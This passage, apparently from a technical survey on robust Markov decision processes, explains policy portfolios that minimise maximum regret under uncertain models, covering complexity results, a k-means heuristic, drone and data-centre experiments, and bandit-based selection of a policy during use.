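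KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds on maintenance problems with two policies and up to 501 states, or up to 100 models. Only the costs vary between models in these problems, so they are weak evidence of how the method scales when transitions differ. Such cases may be much harder, since KAPS could not finish within five minutes on a frozen lake problem with 36 states and five models, even for one policy.

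### Portfolios for continuous regions

Engelen and colleagues apply a similar idea to continuous uncertainty sets. They call a finite set $\Pi$ of stationary policies a portfolio and define its regret as

$$\text{reg}(\Pi)=\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\Big[\min_{\pi\in\Pi}V_M(s_0,\pi)-V_M^*(s_0)\Big].$$

KAPS minimises a portfolio's maximum regret over a finite list of models. This is never higher than the maximum regret of the best single member, but we cannot calculate it from the members' maximum regrets, because these may occur in different models. In the coupled running example, always taking A and always taking B each have a maximum regret of 1, but a portfolio containing both has a maximum regret of 0.

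The motivating example is an actuator, a part that moves a machine, with an unknown amount of slip $p$ between 0 and 1. The planner can set the calibration $c$ to any multiple of 1/8, and the actuator succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The regret of a calibration is therefore its squared distance from $p$ minus the squared distance of the closest available calibration.

| Calibrations in the portfolio | Maximum regret | A value of $p$ where it occurs |
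|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

Halving the distance between neighbouring calibrations divides the maximum regret by four. These portfolios are not the smallest possible. The two calibrations 1/4 and 3/4 also have a maximum regret of 1/16, because every $p$ is within 1/4 of one of them. Policies at the extremes of the set are less useful because part of the range they cover falls outside it.

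### How hard are portfolios to check and build?

Checking whether a given portfolio's regret is below some number is $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete, as it is for a single policy on a coupled region. For portfolios, Engelen and colleagues prove this even when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular, all the policies are deterministic, and no run visits a state twice.

For example, suppose an action leads to the left with unknown probability $p$ and to the right otherwise, and a portfolio contains two policies. One loses 1 on the left and nothing on the right, and the other loses 1 on the right and nothing on the left. A third policy, outside the portfolio, loses nothing on either side. The two policies in the portfolio therefore have regrets $p$ and $1-p$. Each is largest at an extreme value of $p$, but the portfolio's regret is the smaller of the two, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. Checking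 only the extremes would suggest that the portfolio has no regret.

A portfolio of several policies can also link independent unknowns, in effect creating the kind of coupling that rectangularity rules out. Suppose one member's regret is $t+p-q$ and another's is $t+q-p$, where $p$ and $q$ are unrelated probabilities. The portfolio's regret is the smaller of the two, so the opponent can raise it to $t$ only by setting $p$ equal to $q$.

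Building a portfolio adds difficulty. The problem is to decide whether there are $k$ policies such that, for every model, at least one has regret below a given number. For coupled regions, this problem is complete for the class $\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$, which contains questions of the form "are there real numbers such that some polynomial inequalities hold for all other real numbers?" The first numbers are the policies' action probabilities, and the others describe the model. The exact complexity for rectangular regions is open, but the problem is NP-hard there even for one policy.

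### A practical way to build a portfolio

Because exact methods are out of reach for large problems, Engelen and colleagues use a heuristic. It assumes that all the transition probabilities depend on a few unknown parameters, each with a known range:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into ten parts. With two parameters, this gives 100 cells.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP at the middle of each cell. The optimal policies are the candidates.
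3. Calculate each candidate's worst-case cost over each cell, and subtract the lowest achievable cost at the middle of that cell. Each candidate now has a profile of 100 numbers that shows where it does well.
4. Sort the profiles into $k$ clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means, and keep the candidate closest to the centre of each cluster.

Step 3 treats each cell as a rectangular set so that it can use robust value iteration. This ignores the links between states that share a parameter, but because each cell is small, the opponent gains much less than it would if the whole set were treated as rectangular. Step 4 groups policies that do well in the same places, which should give varied portfolios but does not minimise regret directly.

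They tested this on two kinds of problem. In one, a drone crosses a three-dimensional grid to a landing pad when the wind intensity and the failure rate of its controls are unknown. A low route exposes it to the wind and a high route to sudden drops. The value of a policy is the discounted probability of landing. In the other, a controller keeps a data centre's temperature, humidity and job queue within limits when it is unknown how well the cooling works and how strongly the surroundings heat the room. The table gives the largest regret over 1,000 random parameter values, averaged over three repetitions.

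| Problem | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Five policies | Ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 98 states | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Drone, 358 states | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Data centre, 330 states | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

As with KAPS, adding the second policy gave the largest reduction, between 40 and 87 percent. Some of this improvement may come from a weaker starting point than in KAPS, because the single policy here is the candidate closest to the average profile, not the minimax regret policy.

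Engelen and colleagues also compare the portfolios with the best single candidate by step 3 score (0.039, 0.118, 0.146 and 41.50). This comparison is misleading because the scores tend to overestimate regret, since each cell includes models that cannot occur, while the figures in the table come from a sample and can only underestimate it. Even the one-policy portfolio appears to beat the best single candidate on three of the four problems, which would be impossible if both were measured the same way.

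The sample is fairly reliable because the portfolios were built without using the 1,000 test values, so the argument from the section on finite samples applies. With 99 percent confidence, at most about 0.5 percent of the possible parameter values give a higher regret than the largest in the sample. Building the portfolios took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes.

### Finding the right policy during use

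Portfolio regret assumes that the planner always uses the best policy in the portfolio for the true model. KAPS makes the same assumption, but in its setting the planner learns the model before she starts. Engelen and colleagues consider planners who have to find the best policy by trying out those in the portfolio, and their guarantee leaves out the regret incurred while trying them.

The planner treats the choice among policies as a multi-armed bandit problem. She follows one policy for 100 steps, records the total reward and then chooses again. For each policy she keeps a range that probably contains its true average total. She next tries the policy whose range has the highest upper end, so she returns to policies that have done well and to those she has rarely tried. If she had to stop, she would pick the policy whose range has the highest lower end.

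In the data centre problem, with a portfolio of ten policies, the method had picked the best policy in only about half of the test runs after 10,000 trials. By then, the difference in value between the chosen policy and the best one was minimal, because the policies it confused were nearly equally good. The method found the best policy faster in smaller portfolios. A larger portfolio has a lower guaranteed regret but takes longer to achieve it.

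Ten thousand trials of 100 steps take a million steps. This may be acceptable for a data centre that runs all year, but a doctor cannot treat the same patient 10,000 times. The planner also loses reward in every trial of a poor policy, and reinforcement learning measures the total loss as cumulative regret. The planner could probably identify the parameters sooner by watching individual transitions, since the method of Engelen and colleagues uses only the total reward of each run.

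In the coupled running example, the planner's regret depends on this information. If she learns which route is clear before setting out, a portfolio with one policy for each route has no regret. If she does not, but can repeat the journey in the same model, she incurs a regret of 1 at most once and then always takes the clear route. If she travels only once and learns nothing beforehand, the best she can do is toss a coin to choose between the two policies. Her expected regret is then 0.5, which a single randomised policy also achieves.
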